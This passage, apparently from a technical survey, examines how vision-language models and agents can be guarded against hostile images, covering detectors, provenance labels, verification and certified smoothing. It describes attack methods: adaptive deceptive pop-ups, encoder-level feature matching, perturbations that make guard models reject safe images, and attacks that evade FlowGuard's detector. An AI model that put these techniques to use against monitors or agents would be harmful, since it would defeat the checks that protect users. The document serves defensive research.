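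No one has yet shown that a model can enforce the inform-only rule internally. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tried it in a text model by intervening on the residual stream along a learned direction. This reduced the success rate of simple injected commands by 43% in relative terms, but on realistic tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, the attack success rate fell only from 34.6% to 33.8%.

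### What a blank image does to refusals

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* that adding a blank image changes what many models refuse. This should be the easiest of the three cases, since the image contains nothing to obey or believe. They attached a white image of 1024 by 768 pixels to 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones. They tested 17 open-weight models, five of them with reasoning both off and on, for 22 settings in total. A separate model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

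The team summarised each setting by a refusal threshold:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A lower c means more refusals. For Qwen3-VL-2B, c fell from −0.52 without the picture to about −1.25 with it.

The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making 10 stricter and 7 looser. The table gives refusal rates without and with the image, including the largest change in each direction.

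| Model | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% → 74.1% | 90.1% → 96.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5% → 15.6% | 76.9% → 92.5% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 63.5% → 67.0% | 90.1% → 92.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning on (no clear shift) | 40.9% → 45.3% | 92.7% → 91.6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.6% → 4.2% | 48.2% → 23.8% |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning on | 22.9% → 3.0% | 90.7% → 71.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, "Clean" version | 20.9% → 4.8% | 61.8% → 29.3% |

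The picture's content made little difference. Across the settings, the shift caused by an ordinary photograph correlated at 0.97 with the shift caused by the blank image. The team also tried filler text of the same length in 15 clearly affected settings. It did not reproduce the effect in 11 of them. In the other four, the added length alone could explain the shift.

In most settings the picture came after the request, so the causal mask kept the request's states unchanged, and the effect had to arise at later positions. Attention knockout confirmed this in Qwen3-VL-8B. The model refused 46 of 100 harmless requests without the picture and 82 with it, but only 55 when later positions couldn't attend to the image tokens. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the nine extra refusals, which can't come from the picture's content, come either from blocking attention itself or from the later tokens'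 shifted positions, since the image tokens still take up space in the sequence. If the shifted positions are responsible, a mask that enforces the no-reading rule still lets the presence of a picture affect a refusal.

The study used a single set of requests, tested no closed models, and didn't grade whether the answers to harmful requests were harmful. It also doesn't explain why some models become stricter and others looser. But it shows a kind of influence that the inform-only and authorship rules don't address, because both rules are about an image's content.

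### Why one run can't settle the question

All three rules require a way to tell whether the image changed an action. Suppose the agent clicks "continue" on the shop page while a monitor records every attention weight. The record will show that the text positions read the image, as they do in every run without a mask, but not whether the agent would have clicked the same button without reading it.

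Suppose one agent always clicks the lower right corner and another clicks whichever button the page names. If the page names a button in the lower right corner, both agents click it. A monitor that has access only to the page and the click can't tell the agents apart, although the page's wording controls only the second agent.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved a general limit of this kind. The proof covers every mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops the program before a forbidden one, which includes Anderson's reference monitor. Such a mechanism can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

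- It judges each run by itself, without reference to other runs.
- Once a run has broken it, no later step can repair the violation.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

A safety property is a policy whose violations can be detected by watching a single run. "Send no message after reading a file" is one, and so is access control. A policy that restricts information flow is not a safety property, because whether x influenced y in one run depends partly on the values y takes in other possible runs.

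A monitor can still prevent information flow by enforcing a stricter policy, but it will also forbid some harmless runs. The span veto, for example, enforces the rule "No outside position reads the image." This rule applies to individual reads and implies noninterference, but it also forbids reading the invoice total. Schneider's limit doesn't apply to mechanisms that have information about alternative runs, so another approach may be to use such a mechanism.

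*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a policy on the whole set of runs a system can produce. For deterministic systems, a form of noninterference belongs to a class of hyperproperties called 2-safety, in which two finite runs are enough to prove a violation. For visual influence, the two runs would have the same request and different images but end in different actions. Clarkson and Schneider proved that any 2-safety policy on a system S is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of S × S, a system that runs two copies of S side by side. A monitor that watches both copies can therefore detect a violation that can't be detected from either one alone.

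Noninterference has to hold for every pair of images, so one pair that leads to different actions disproves it, while a pair that leads to the same action shows only that those two images do. Establishing it for every pair takes a proof such as Russinovich's induction over the layers.

### Comparing runs with and without the image

The simplest version of this test runs the agent once with the image and once without it, then compares the proposed actions. If the model samples its words at random, the actions may differ by chance, so the designer has to make the same random choices in both runs or compare probabilities. The designer must also decide whether to replace the image with a blank one or remove it entirely, since Qwen3-VL-2B refuses far more often with a blank image than with none. Comparing against a blank image isolates the effect of the picture's content, while comparing against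 text alone also includes the effect of having an image at all.

Legitimate use fails this test too. When asked to pay an invoice, the agent pays $420 if it sees the image and asks for the amount if it doesn't. The actions also differ if an attacker has changed the account number. The to-do list and the shop page fail too, because the agent can't do either task without seeing the image. A system that rejected every difference would enforce the no-reading rule and roughly double the computation.

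He and colleagues address this by weakening the untrusted content in the second run instead of removing it. They define the control effect of that content on a proposed tool call c as:

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of the call given the original content, and p₀(c) is its probability if the content could supply facts but no orders. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.009, the effect is log 100, or about 4.6. Nobody can construct the second case exactly, so a language model approximates it by rewriting the content. It turns structured data into sentences, changes "You should send the report" to "The text states that the report should be sent", and replaces a claim that a payment is required with a claim that it is relevant.

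AttriGuard then asks the agent for its next action again, using the same action history but the rewritten content. The original call goes ahead if the second run proposes the same tool with the same arguments. If the tool matches but the arguments differ, a separate model judges whether the call is consistent with the user's task. If the second run doesn't propose that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call. The agent still works from the original content, because rewriting can lose details it needs. The method uses about twice as many tokens and lowers performance on harmless tasks by about 3%. It works only on text. For a screenshot, the rewriting would have to weaken the words without disturbing the layout the agent needs for clicking, which He and colleagues didn't attempt.

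*AgentSentry* (2026) runs the agent four times, with the user's request either present or masked and the content either original or cleaned. If the agent still proposes a sensitive action with the request masked, the request can't be the cause.

A newer method, *AVERT* (2026), applies a related idea to adversarial images. It flags an answer if it stays likely under unrelated questions but becomes unlikely once the software removes anomalous values from the model's computation. In one example, an altered image made the model describe zebras whatever the user asked. *AVERT* flagged the answer and generated a new one without the anomalous values. The test detects answers that don't depend on the question, so it would probably be weaker against the *Repeat-After-Me* attack, which lets the model answer the user while obeying the attacker.

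### FlowGuard: learning what normal influence looks like

FlowGuard doesn't ask whether the image had an effect, but whether the effect resembles those of harmless images. Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, run the model three times: with only the user's text, with only the image and a neutral prompt such as "Describe this image", and with both. Each run gives a probability distribution over the first token of the reply. Calling these Pₜ, Pᵥ and Pₘ, FlowGuard computes four numbers:

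- Uᵥ = KL(Pₘ ‖ Pₜ), which measures how far adding the image moves the prediction away from the text-only one
- Uₜ = KL(Pₘ ‖ Pᵥ), which does the same for adding the user's text
- R = 1 − JSD(Pₜ ‖ Pᵥ), which measures how well the text-only and image-only predictions agree
- S = ½[H(Pₜ) + H(Pᵥ)] − H(Pₘ), which measures how much less uncertain the model is with both inputs than with one

KL and JSD are standard measures of the difference between distributions, and H measures uncertainty. Suppose the text alone makes "yes" and "no" equally likely, and the image raises "yes" to 90%. Then Uᵥ is about 0.53 bits whether the image is a useful photograph or an attack, so FlowGuard uses the four numbers together. It learns their usual pattern from 10,000 harmless photograph-question pairs, then flags outliers.

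The team tested FlowGuard mainly on jailbreaks, attacks that try to make a model produce harmful content. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it cut the strongest attack's success rate from 96.0% to 8.7%, and no attack in the main comparison succeeded against it more than 14.2% of the time. FlowGuard flagged 2.4% of harmless inputs. Accuracy fell from 79.4% to 77.1% on ordinary visual questions and from 56.2% to 53.8% on photographs taken by blind people.

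Yeon and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and tries to keep the four numbers close to their average for harmless inputs. A higher stealth weight means the attacker puts more effort into this.

| Stealth weight | Attack success without blocking | Anomaly score (flagged above 0.5) | Separation from harmless inputs (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5% | 0.82 | 0.962 |
| 0.1 | 88.2% | 0.76 | 0.918 |
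| 1 | 42.1% | 0.61 | 0.781 |
| 10 | 6.8% | 0.48 | 0.518 |

They conclude that an attacker can succeed or avoid detection but not both, though the third row leaves some doubt. Its separation of 0.781 means that a randomly chosen attack looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless input only 78% of the time, so the two groups overlap. The table doesn't give the share of attacks that both succeeded and escaped detection. The attacker also aimed for the harmless average instead of optimising against the detector's own score.

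FlowGuard's results may not carry over to agents. It was trained on questions about photographs, not tasks on screenshots. It also checks only the first token, which can be the same in a payment call whichever account number follows. The main problem is that it treats unusual influence as forbidden influence, so it may allow an advertiser's button that affects an agent in an ordinary way and forbid a user's to-do list that affects it in an unusual way.

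### The inseparability argument

These methods all estimate which influence is legitimate. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue that a standard model can't guarantee the right decision. Under their requirement, semantic-faithful control, two untrusted inputs with the same meaning must lead to the same control decisions, such as whether to refuse or call a tool. An input may therefore influence these decisions only through its meaning, not its encoding.

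This requirement is weak, since a model that obeyed every injected command, regardless of phrasing, would meet it. Many models still seem to fail it. If the requirement extends to images, a blank picture shouldn't change a refusal, because it adds no meaning to the request. Their failure is arguably better evidence for the argument than the paper's own experiment, in which five injection techniques failed to reverse a single refusal in two models.

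The argument has four premises:

1. Shared representation. A model converts instructions and data into vectors in the same way, so the word "send" starts as the same vector in both. With three common tokenizers, 62 to 82% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages.
2. Provenance error. Suppose an observer sees a vector and has to guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with both equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With a TV of 0.9, even the best guesser is wrong 5% of the time.
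3. Exposed control paths. The positions that produce a refusal or a tool call attend to untrusted tokens, so untrusted values enter the decision.
4. Finite training coverage. A single request has endless paraphrases, translations and odd spellings. Training covers only some of them, and correct behaviour on those doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only within the shared computation can guarantee semantic-faithful control. In their abstract, they call perfect prevention of prompt injection "impossible" in such models, but the last premise doesn't establish that. A model may behave correctly on inputs it never saw in training. The premise shows that training examples can't prove that it will, but a proof from the finished weights might still be possible.

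The provenance premise is also partly an assumption. The overlap is certain for the initial token vectors, but deeper layers add context that could separate trusted from untrusted content completely. Pant and colleagues assume this doesn't happen. In support, they measured the maximum mean discrepancy between system prompts and user messages in Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 0.61 at the first layer they measured to 0.91 at layer 8 and fell to 0.76 at layer 31. This doesn't measure overlap directly, and it can be small even when two distributions don't overlap at all. The prompts and messages also differ in subject and style, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the source.

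The theorem explicitly excludes designs in which a hard mask or typed attention stops untrusted positions from feeding the control decision, separate encoders process trusted and untrusted input, or a policy engine outside the model authorises tool calls. It therefore doesn't apply to the span veto.

Inferring an image's source from a vector is also unnecessary, because the serving software tracks which positions hold the image. Pant and colleagues reply that a position encodes a location, not a source, and that attackers can forge the markers around untrusted text. Both points are weak for a VLM whose software places the image itself, since a picture of a marker never becomes a marker token.

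Their other, stronger answer is that the control positions still read the untrusted content, even with perfect knowledge of the source. They accept that the theorem would not apply if a tamper-proof source label were preserved through every layer. This may concede too much, because unless the architecture also enforces the label, the model has to learn what to do with it, and finite training coverage is again a problem.

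A token's source isn't enough to determine what the token may influence. On the shop page, the button the user needs and the advertiser's button have the same source and would carry the same label. A photographed to-do list and a photographed advertisement also arrive at the same kind of position. The agent needs the user's request to know that it should follow one and not the other, and if the request is ambiguous, it has to ask the user.

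## Tamper-proofness when the attacker supplies the input

To weigh an image against the user's request, a check inside a VLM has to work from activations, and the attacker's image partly determines those activations. This makes Anderson's requirement of tamper-proofness harder to meet than in an operating system, where it covers three things:

- Code: no subject can alter the program that carries out the check.
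- Stored state: no subject can alter the data that the program relies on, such as the access matrix.
- Decision: no subject can get a wrong answer out of the intact program and data.

An operating system protects the code and the stored state by keeping them in memory that user programs can't write to. Its decisions are then almost automatically correct, because each one depends only on the user's identity and a cell of the matrix.

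Ordinary measures still protect the code and weights of a served VLM. The weights don't change while the model runs, an image arrives only as data, and the operator can use file permissions and checksums to prevent or detect changes. But this protection no longer ensures correct decisions, because an attacker may be able to get a wrong answer from a learned check by choosing the right pixels.

### Whether untrusted input is a problem in itself

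One objection is that every monitor reads untrusted input, and file permissions are still useful even though the program asking to open a file supplies its name. They work because the name only determines which cell of the matrix the system looks up. Every cell holds the right answer for its file, so no name can turn a refusal into permission. This assumes that the code handling the name has no errors, which is one reason Anderson wanted a mechanism small enough to verify.

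A learned check can give the wrong answer on some inputs even when its code has no errors. Suppose it computes a score w · h from an activation vector h, where w has length one, and blocks the image if the score exceeds a threshold. If an attack image scores 0.3 above the threshold, moving h by slightly more than 0.3 in the direction opposite to w gets the image past the check. In Qwen3-VL-4B, h has 2,560 dimensions, so the attack can still have its effect through the other 2,559. The attacker has to find pixels that produce such an h and may fail, but the design doesn't guarantee that no such pixels exist.

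Robust declassification, a property of programs discussed in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026), makes the problem precise. It requires that an attacker who interferes with a program learn no more than one who only watches it. For example, the statement p := u × s violates this property if s is secret and the attacker can see p and set u. When u is 0, an attacker who only watches sees 0, but one who sets u to 1 can read s.

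The same can happen in an agent if u is the verdict of a learned check and s is a private detail about the user. If a picture can switch the verdict from 0 to 1, it can cause the agent to release the detail, even though the check ran and its weights are intact. Kanniwadi and Myers define a program as secure if a weaker attacker could achieve everything that a stronger one can. For a gate, the weaker attacker would be one who can't influence the verdict. Their proofs cover a small programming language, not neural networks.

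### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The best recent evidence on adaptive attackers comes from tests of defences outside the model. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong et al., 2026) introduces AdaptiveVPI, a set of 360 web pages with deceptive pop-ups. Half are for computer-use agents, which receive only a screenshot, and half for browser-use agents, which also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. Each pop-up looks like an ordinary message, such as a notice that the user's session has expired. Its button starts a download or leads to the attacker's sign-in or permission page, but the destination appears only in the page's code.

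A run counts as a compromise if the agent requests the file, types into the sign-in form or grants the permission before the defence raises an alarm. The researchers ran each page three times with Qwen3-VL-8B as the agent. They first used fixed pop-ups, then let a language model reword each pop-up and choose its background over up to 10 rounds, using feedback from the defence. This adaptive attacker knew how the defence worked but didn't have its weights.

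The adaptive attack compromised an average of 91.99% of runs across 11 defence configurations for browser-use agents, and 91.87% across 10 configurations for computer-use agents. The table includes the defences that had the most effect on the fixed pages. The averages for fixed pages are calculated from the study's figures.

| Defence | What it inspects or changes | Browser-use, fixed | Browser-use, adaptive | Computer-use, fixed | Computer-use, adaptive |
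|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| WARD-2B | Screenshot, task and page code | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | Screenshot | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | Proposed action | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | Examples in the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| Average of all | – | 81.4% | 92.0% | 78.2% | 91.9% |

The averages above 90% are weak evidence about adaptation, because most of the defences hardly worked on the fixed pages either. SnapGuard's result is more informative. Nearly all its alarms came from a measure of the screenshot's visual complexity, which plain pages triggered. The attacker could replace a plain background with a screenshot of a real website, which probably explains much of the rise in compromises. The attacker never changed SnapGuard's code or thresholds, but could set a quantity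 that its decision depended on.

WARD-2B failed for a different reason. It let most of the AdaptiveVPI pages through even before the attacker adapted, because their visible text was harmless. It did stop every attack on the browser-use agent in an older benchmark whose pop-ups openly state the malicious task.

If two pages look identical but their buttons lead to different places, a computer-use agent receives the same pixels and computes the same activations for both. No internal check on those activations, however well trained, can tell the pages apart.

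The researchers also retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages, which lowered the compromise rate to zero for both agents. But its false alarm rate on legitimate pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the computer-use agent and to 76.7% for the browser-use agent. The zero compromise rate also seems to apply only to the fixed pages, since the researchers compare it with the rates for those pages and report no new search against the retrained detector.

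All of this is only indirect evidence about a gate inside the network, because none of the defences reads the agent's own activations. They inspect screenshots, page text or proposed actions, or change the prompt. The closest is a classifier that uses an embedding of the screenshot, and it raised no alarms on the fixed pages. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues note that researchers have also evaded detectors that read a model's activations. The study's attackers were fairly weak, with only 10 rounds and no pixel-level optimisation, so its rates aren't upper limits.

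A defence can look much stronger than it is when the attacks used to test it weren't adapted to it. Chen and colleagues added a system-prompt warning that instructions inside images don't come from the user. Their attack's success rate fell from 85% to 14% on one commercial model, and from 47% to 36% and 11% on the other two. They caution that they had optimised the images against undefended models, so these figures don't show what an attacker who knew about the warning could do.

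Early results from inside the network also call for caution. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of attacks on wearable devices, compares the image tokens of a suspect picture with those of a cleaned copy and moves the ones that differ most closer to their values in the copy. On a navigation task, this lowered the attack success rate from 34.6% to 7.6% in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and from 3.8% to zero in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The study describes this as a preliminary exploration. The method also relies on a separate defence to produce the cleaned copy, so if an attacker's instruction gets past that defence, the internal check has a bad reference.

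*Localize and Neutralize* may also be vulnerable, because an attacker who knew that it masks only a few image tokens could try to spread the attack's effect over more of them.

### Attacks through the vision encoder

A gate in the language model comes after the vision encoder, so it receives the encoder's representation of the picture. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked only the encoder. They altered a picture in small steps until the encoder's vectors for it resembled those for a chosen target picture. In one example, the model was given an altered photograph of a military tank and described an ambulance.

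The attacker needs the encoder's weights but not the language model's. In the four open models tested, the encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. Developers also reuse encoders. For example, the 3-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL share an encoder.

The experiment used 1,000 randomly matched pairs of photographs and limited the change in each pixel to 5%, 10% or 20% of the brightness range. When the aim was only to make the description wrong, the attack succeeded at least 93% of the time in every model, even at the 5% limit. Making the model describe the target photograph was much harder. At the 10% limit, this worked for 47% of pairs in Granite Vision, 28% in FastVLM, 21% in Qwen2.5-VL and 2% in Phi-3.5-Vision. A small language model judged whether the descriptions matched, so some of these successes may be judging errors.

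The attack minimises the distance between the two pictures' vectors. If the distance reached zero, every later computation would be the same for both pictures, so no check after the encoder could distinguish them. In a model like Qwen3-VL, the features from the encoder's intermediate levels would also have to match. The success rates for chosen targets suggest that real attacks often fall well short of an exact match, so a gate might detect the remaining difference, although Zini and colleagues did not test one.

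This doesn't violate complete mediation, because a gate could still check every read of an image token that describes the wrong object, just as a file system can control who reads a document without knowing whether the document is true. But it matters for any rule that lets an image supply facts, because the attacker can choose some of those facts without putting any suspicious words in the picture.

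### Making a check reject safe images

An attacker may also want the check to reject harmless requests. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) attacked guard models, which screen a user's text and images before the main model receives them. They altered harmless photographs so that the guards would classify them as unsafe. An attacker could post such pictures online, and the guard would then block ordinary requests from people who used them.

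Because the attacker doesn't know what request will accompany the picture, the researchers shifted each picture's features towards those of many unsafe pictures instead of optimising for one request. They tested four guards on requests written to resemble real use, such as image editing. With changes of at most 8 or 16 of 256 brightness levels, between 70% and 86% of attempts succeeded. They could also make a guard assign a harmless picture to a category they had picked, such as violent crimes, which worked in about 80% of attempts against Llama Guard 3 Vision.

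These attacks required the guard's weights, and pictures made for one guard fooled another less than 4% of the time. Shi and colleagues attribute this to differences between the guards' vision encoders. Keeping a gate's weights secret would therefore help against this attack, but less so if the gate were built on an openly available encoder. Preprocessing the pictures helped only a little. With the smaller change to the pictures, smoothing lowered the success rate against Llama Guard 3 Vision from 78.4% to 61.4%, and JPEG compression lowered it to 71.2%.

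Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to deny access by default is less safe for a learned check than for a file system. Blocking whenever the check's confidence is low limits the damage from attacks it can't recognise, but it also lets an attacker stop the agent from working by supplying inputs that lower that confidence. Frequent false alarms may lead users to switch the check off.

### Labels that the input can't change

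A designer can avoid part of the problem by not relying on the model to identify the source of its input. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, propose Provenance-Aware Transformers, in which the application labels every token with its source before the model runs. The label is 0 for the operator's instructions, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user's input and other permitted content, and 3 for untrusted content. Tokens from a web page keep label 3 even if the page's text is written to look like a system message.

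The model uses the label in two ways. It adds a learned vector for the label to each token's own vector at the input, and it changes the attention score according to the labels of the two positions:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the labels, and B is a table of 16 learned numbers shared by all heads and layers. In the final stage of training, the entries of B start at a large negative number, −δ, where the model's output or the user's input reads untrusted content, and at zero elsewhere.

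| Part of the design | What determines it | Can untrusted content change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The application | No |
| Table B and label vectors | Training | No, because they don't change at run time |
| Match between query and key | The weights and the current input | Yes |

This is weaker than the span veto because of the last row. As with the learned gates of Shilov and colleagues, the untrusted token's weight shrinks but never reaches zero, so content that raises its own score by δ cancels the suppression. An attacker can use gradients to change the score, although, as Zhang, Huang and Gu correctly argue, the attacker has no gradient that could change a token's label.

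The suppression worked well in practice. The team fine-tuned four text-only models of 360 million to 8 billion parameters. On three sets of injection attacks that differed from the training data, at most 0.05% succeeded. They then gave attackers full access to the weights of their Llama 3 8B model. One attack succeeded in 50.7% of cases against the original model and 1.4% against the labelled one. A second attack's success rate fell from 48.4% to 1.6% according to the results table, although the text gives slightly different figures. The second attack still succeeded in 19.7% of cases after ordinary fine-tuning on injection examples without the labels, so the labels contributed to the improvement. However, each attack optimised a reusable string for many inputs, which is usually weaker than optimising one for a single input.

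The way the team labelled its data matters more. In the training examples, they inserted the attacker's instruction into a document and gave label 3 to the instruction alone, leaving the rest of the document at label 2. They built the held-out test set the same way. A real application can record that a document came from the web, but not which sentence is the attack, so it would have to give the whole document label 3. The model would then suppress the useful content too, as Zhang, Huang and Gu acknowledge. Their test of general usefulness doesn't measure this loss because it consisted of 805 open-ended instructions.

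The experiments included no images. Extending the design to a VLM looks straightforward, since the software already tracks which positions hold the image and could give them all label 3. The change to the attention scores would also apply to features that enter those positions in later layers, though not to the memory in recurrent layers. But the whole screenshot would share one label, so suppressing the screenshot would come close to imposing the no-reading rule on the agent, without the guarantee that an exact mask provides.

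### Changes over time

A learned check can fail after the operator updates the model, even if no attacker has altered the weights, because it depends on how a particular model represents images. The vector w in the earlier example might then measure something unrelated, although its file would still match its checksum. Fine-tuning can also change the route that image information takes through the model, as it did when Serra and colleagues trained models with the end-of-image token masked. The operator therefore has to treat the model and its check as a single unit and repeat the attacks after every update to either.

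The software that runs the model must also use table B. When Zhang, Huang and Gu set the table to zero but kept the rest of their trained Llama model, injections succeeded in 72% of cases on their main test set, compared with 32.5% in the original model. An operator who loaded these weights into serving software that ignores the table would presumably also get a model that is easier to attack than the original, without any error message.

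Shared caches create a similar risk. The label vectors enter at the input, so the cached keys and values depend on the labels. Suppose a user uploads a photograph, which the application labels as permitted, and an agent later finds the same photograph on an untrusted web page. If the server looks up cached states by the picture alone, it will reuse those computed under the permitted label. The server has to include the labels in the lookup, just as the span veto requires separate caches for groups with different permissions.

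## Verifying a check that is part of a neural network

A check that has survived every attack its operator tried may still fail on the next picture. Anderson therefore wanted a mechanism small enough to analyse completely. He asked designers to prove that a model of the mechanism is secure, then show that the system they built matches the model. He judged that no commercial system of 1972 could meet this standard.

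### A verified kernel and an unverified encoder

At least one operating system kernel, seL4, now comes close to full verification. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full hardware privileges and keeps programs apart. It has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code (Heiser, *seL4*, 2026). Its developers proved that the C code does what the specification describes, that the compiled program matches the C code, and that the specification enforces confidentiality, integrity and availability. The initial proof about the C code took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code. The proofs now total 1.3 million lines, according to seL4's *Fact Sheet*. The effort grows with the square of the specification's size. The guarantee covers only a single processor core, assumes that the hardware works correctly, and doesn't rule out leaks through timing.

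The vision encoder in *GroundAnything*, by comparison, has about 401 million weights. Weights aren't lines of code, and the program that runs an encoder can be quite short, but it only specifies sums and products. Whether the encoder represents a photograph of a tank as a tank depends on the weights, which are learned in training.

The lack of a specification is a bigger obstacle than the network's size. seL4's developers could write down what each kernel operation should do, but nobody has a formal definition of which arrays of pixels show a tank. *The Proof*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, warns that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Heiser adds that nobody can formally verify that a specification has all the properties people expect of it, because those expectations are informal.

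### Three claims about a gate

People who call a gate "verified" could mean any of three claims:

| Claim | What it depends on | Can anyone prove it for a full-size VLM? |
|---|---|---|
| No information from the image reaches the text | Which positions can read which | Yes |
| Small changes to the pixels don't alter the decision | The weights, the picture and the size of the change | Yes, with high statistical confidence, for very small changes |
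| Hostile instructions in the image have no effect | What counts as hostile, given the user's request | No, because there is no agreed formal statement to prove |

Russinovich proves the claim about information for the span veto, and the proof is no harder for a large model than for a small one.

Users care most about the claim about hostile instructions. *AVERT* gives a working definition in which an attacker alters a clean image to produce a target output, and the defence should remove the injected behaviour without changing answers about clean images. This is enough to score an experiment, because the experimenter knows which images are altered and what the target is. A proof about all images would need a rule that determines, for any image and request, whether the image is an attack, which is the judgement the gate itself is supposed to make. The rule could not rely on the text alone,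 because "Send payment to account 7731" can be an attack on one invoice and an ordinary line on another.

Without a formal statement, researchers can only measure how well a check works. *SecPO* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to resist instructions injected as text, then tested it with the adaptive attack from *Repeat-After-Me*. With up to 1,600 queries, the attack never succeeded on any of its three goals, whereas its success rates against the undefended model and an earlier defence were 77 to 100%. Accuracy on harmless documents fell only from 96.0% to 95.2%. The attack's failure is strong evidence that the model resists it, but a different search might still find an image that works.

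### Randomised smoothing

The claim about small changes does have a precise statement, and randomised smoothing can establish it for a network of any size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes the method for image classifiers:

1. Add random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Run the classifier on the noisy copy and record its verdict.
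3. Repeat this many times and return the most common verdict.

Let pA be a lower bound on the probability of the winning verdict and pB an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. The majority verdict then stays the same for every change to the picture that is shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, where black is 0 and white is 1.

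The formula works because when an attacker shifts the picture slightly, the clouds of noisy copies around the old and new pictures still largely overlap, so the vote can't change much. With two possible verdicts, a shift of length δ lowers the winner's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − δ/σ) at worst. Suppose σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01. After a shift of 0.25, the winner still has at least about 91% of the vote. Its guaranteed share falls to 50% at a shift of R = 0.125 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 0.58.

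That is a very small change for an image. In experiments, an attacker can often change every pixel value by up to 8/255. A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 values, so such a change can have a length of 8/255 × √338,688 ≈ 18.3, about 31 times the radius of 0.58. A change of length 0.58 spread evenly over the image alters each value by only a quarter of one brightness level.

Visible text is also far outside the radius. Turning one white pixel black changes three values by 1 each, a change of length √3, or about 1.73. The certificate can't cover a line of added text, although the classifier may happen to resist one. More noise would increase the radius, but to reach 18.3 with the same vote, σ would have to be about 7.8. Noise at nearly eight times the range from black to white would make the picture unrecognisable.

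### Certified defences for vision-language models

A VLM answers in sentences, so smoothing needs a way to group its answers into a few verdicts. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, had a second model judge whether each answer was harmful. They tested this on LLaVA 1.6 with σ = 0.5 and up to 10,000 noisy copies of each image, using harmful requests from an earlier study of adversarial images. The average radius was similar to those of ordinary image classifiers. The formula gives a radius of only about 1.6 even when all 10,000 answers are harmless. In one of the four examples they plot, the method certified nothing because the model's answers to the noisy images were mostly harmful.

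The copies can run in parallel, which shortens the delay. On four A100 GPUs, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds, compared with about 1.6 seconds for an ordinary answer, and gave about half the radius that 10,000 copies gave. A run with 1,000 copies took 38 seconds.

Seferis and colleagues also prove that the certificate remains valid when the judge makes mistakes, as long as its error rate is below 50%. Their proof assumes that the judge mislabels harmless and harmful answers at the same rate. If instead 45% of the answers are harmless and the judge recognises all of them, but also passes 40% of the harmful ones, it would label 67% of the answers harmless. The method would then certify the model as harmless even though 55% of its answers are harmful.

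The certificate also applies only if the user's text stays fixed. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu et al., 2026) covers an attacker who changes a limited number of words as well as the pixels. The paper applies this to a safety filter for cases in which the text and the image are each harmless alone but dangerous together. It shows that separate certificates for the text and the image don't guarantee the joint decision, because an attack can stay within both limits and still change that decision. On the same kind of cases, a method that keeps random parts of the text and image certified nothing.

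The filter also uses a threshold below a majority, flagging a pair if the probability of an "unsafe" verdict under noise exceeds a small number τ. For changes to the image alone, the radius becomes σ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). With the values from the earlier example and τ = 0.01, this gives about 1.16, twice the previous radius. A lower threshold suits a gate that must not miss attacks, but it also makes the filter flag more harmless pairs.

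Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the vision encoder instead of the final answer, which is relevant to the attacks on encoders by Zini and colleagues. Their smoothed encoder averages the features of many noisy copies. They prove a lower limit on the cosine similarity between the features of the original picture and the smoothed features of the altered one. The similarity stays at or above 0.5 for changes up to

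R = σ(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) − Φ⁻¹(0.75))

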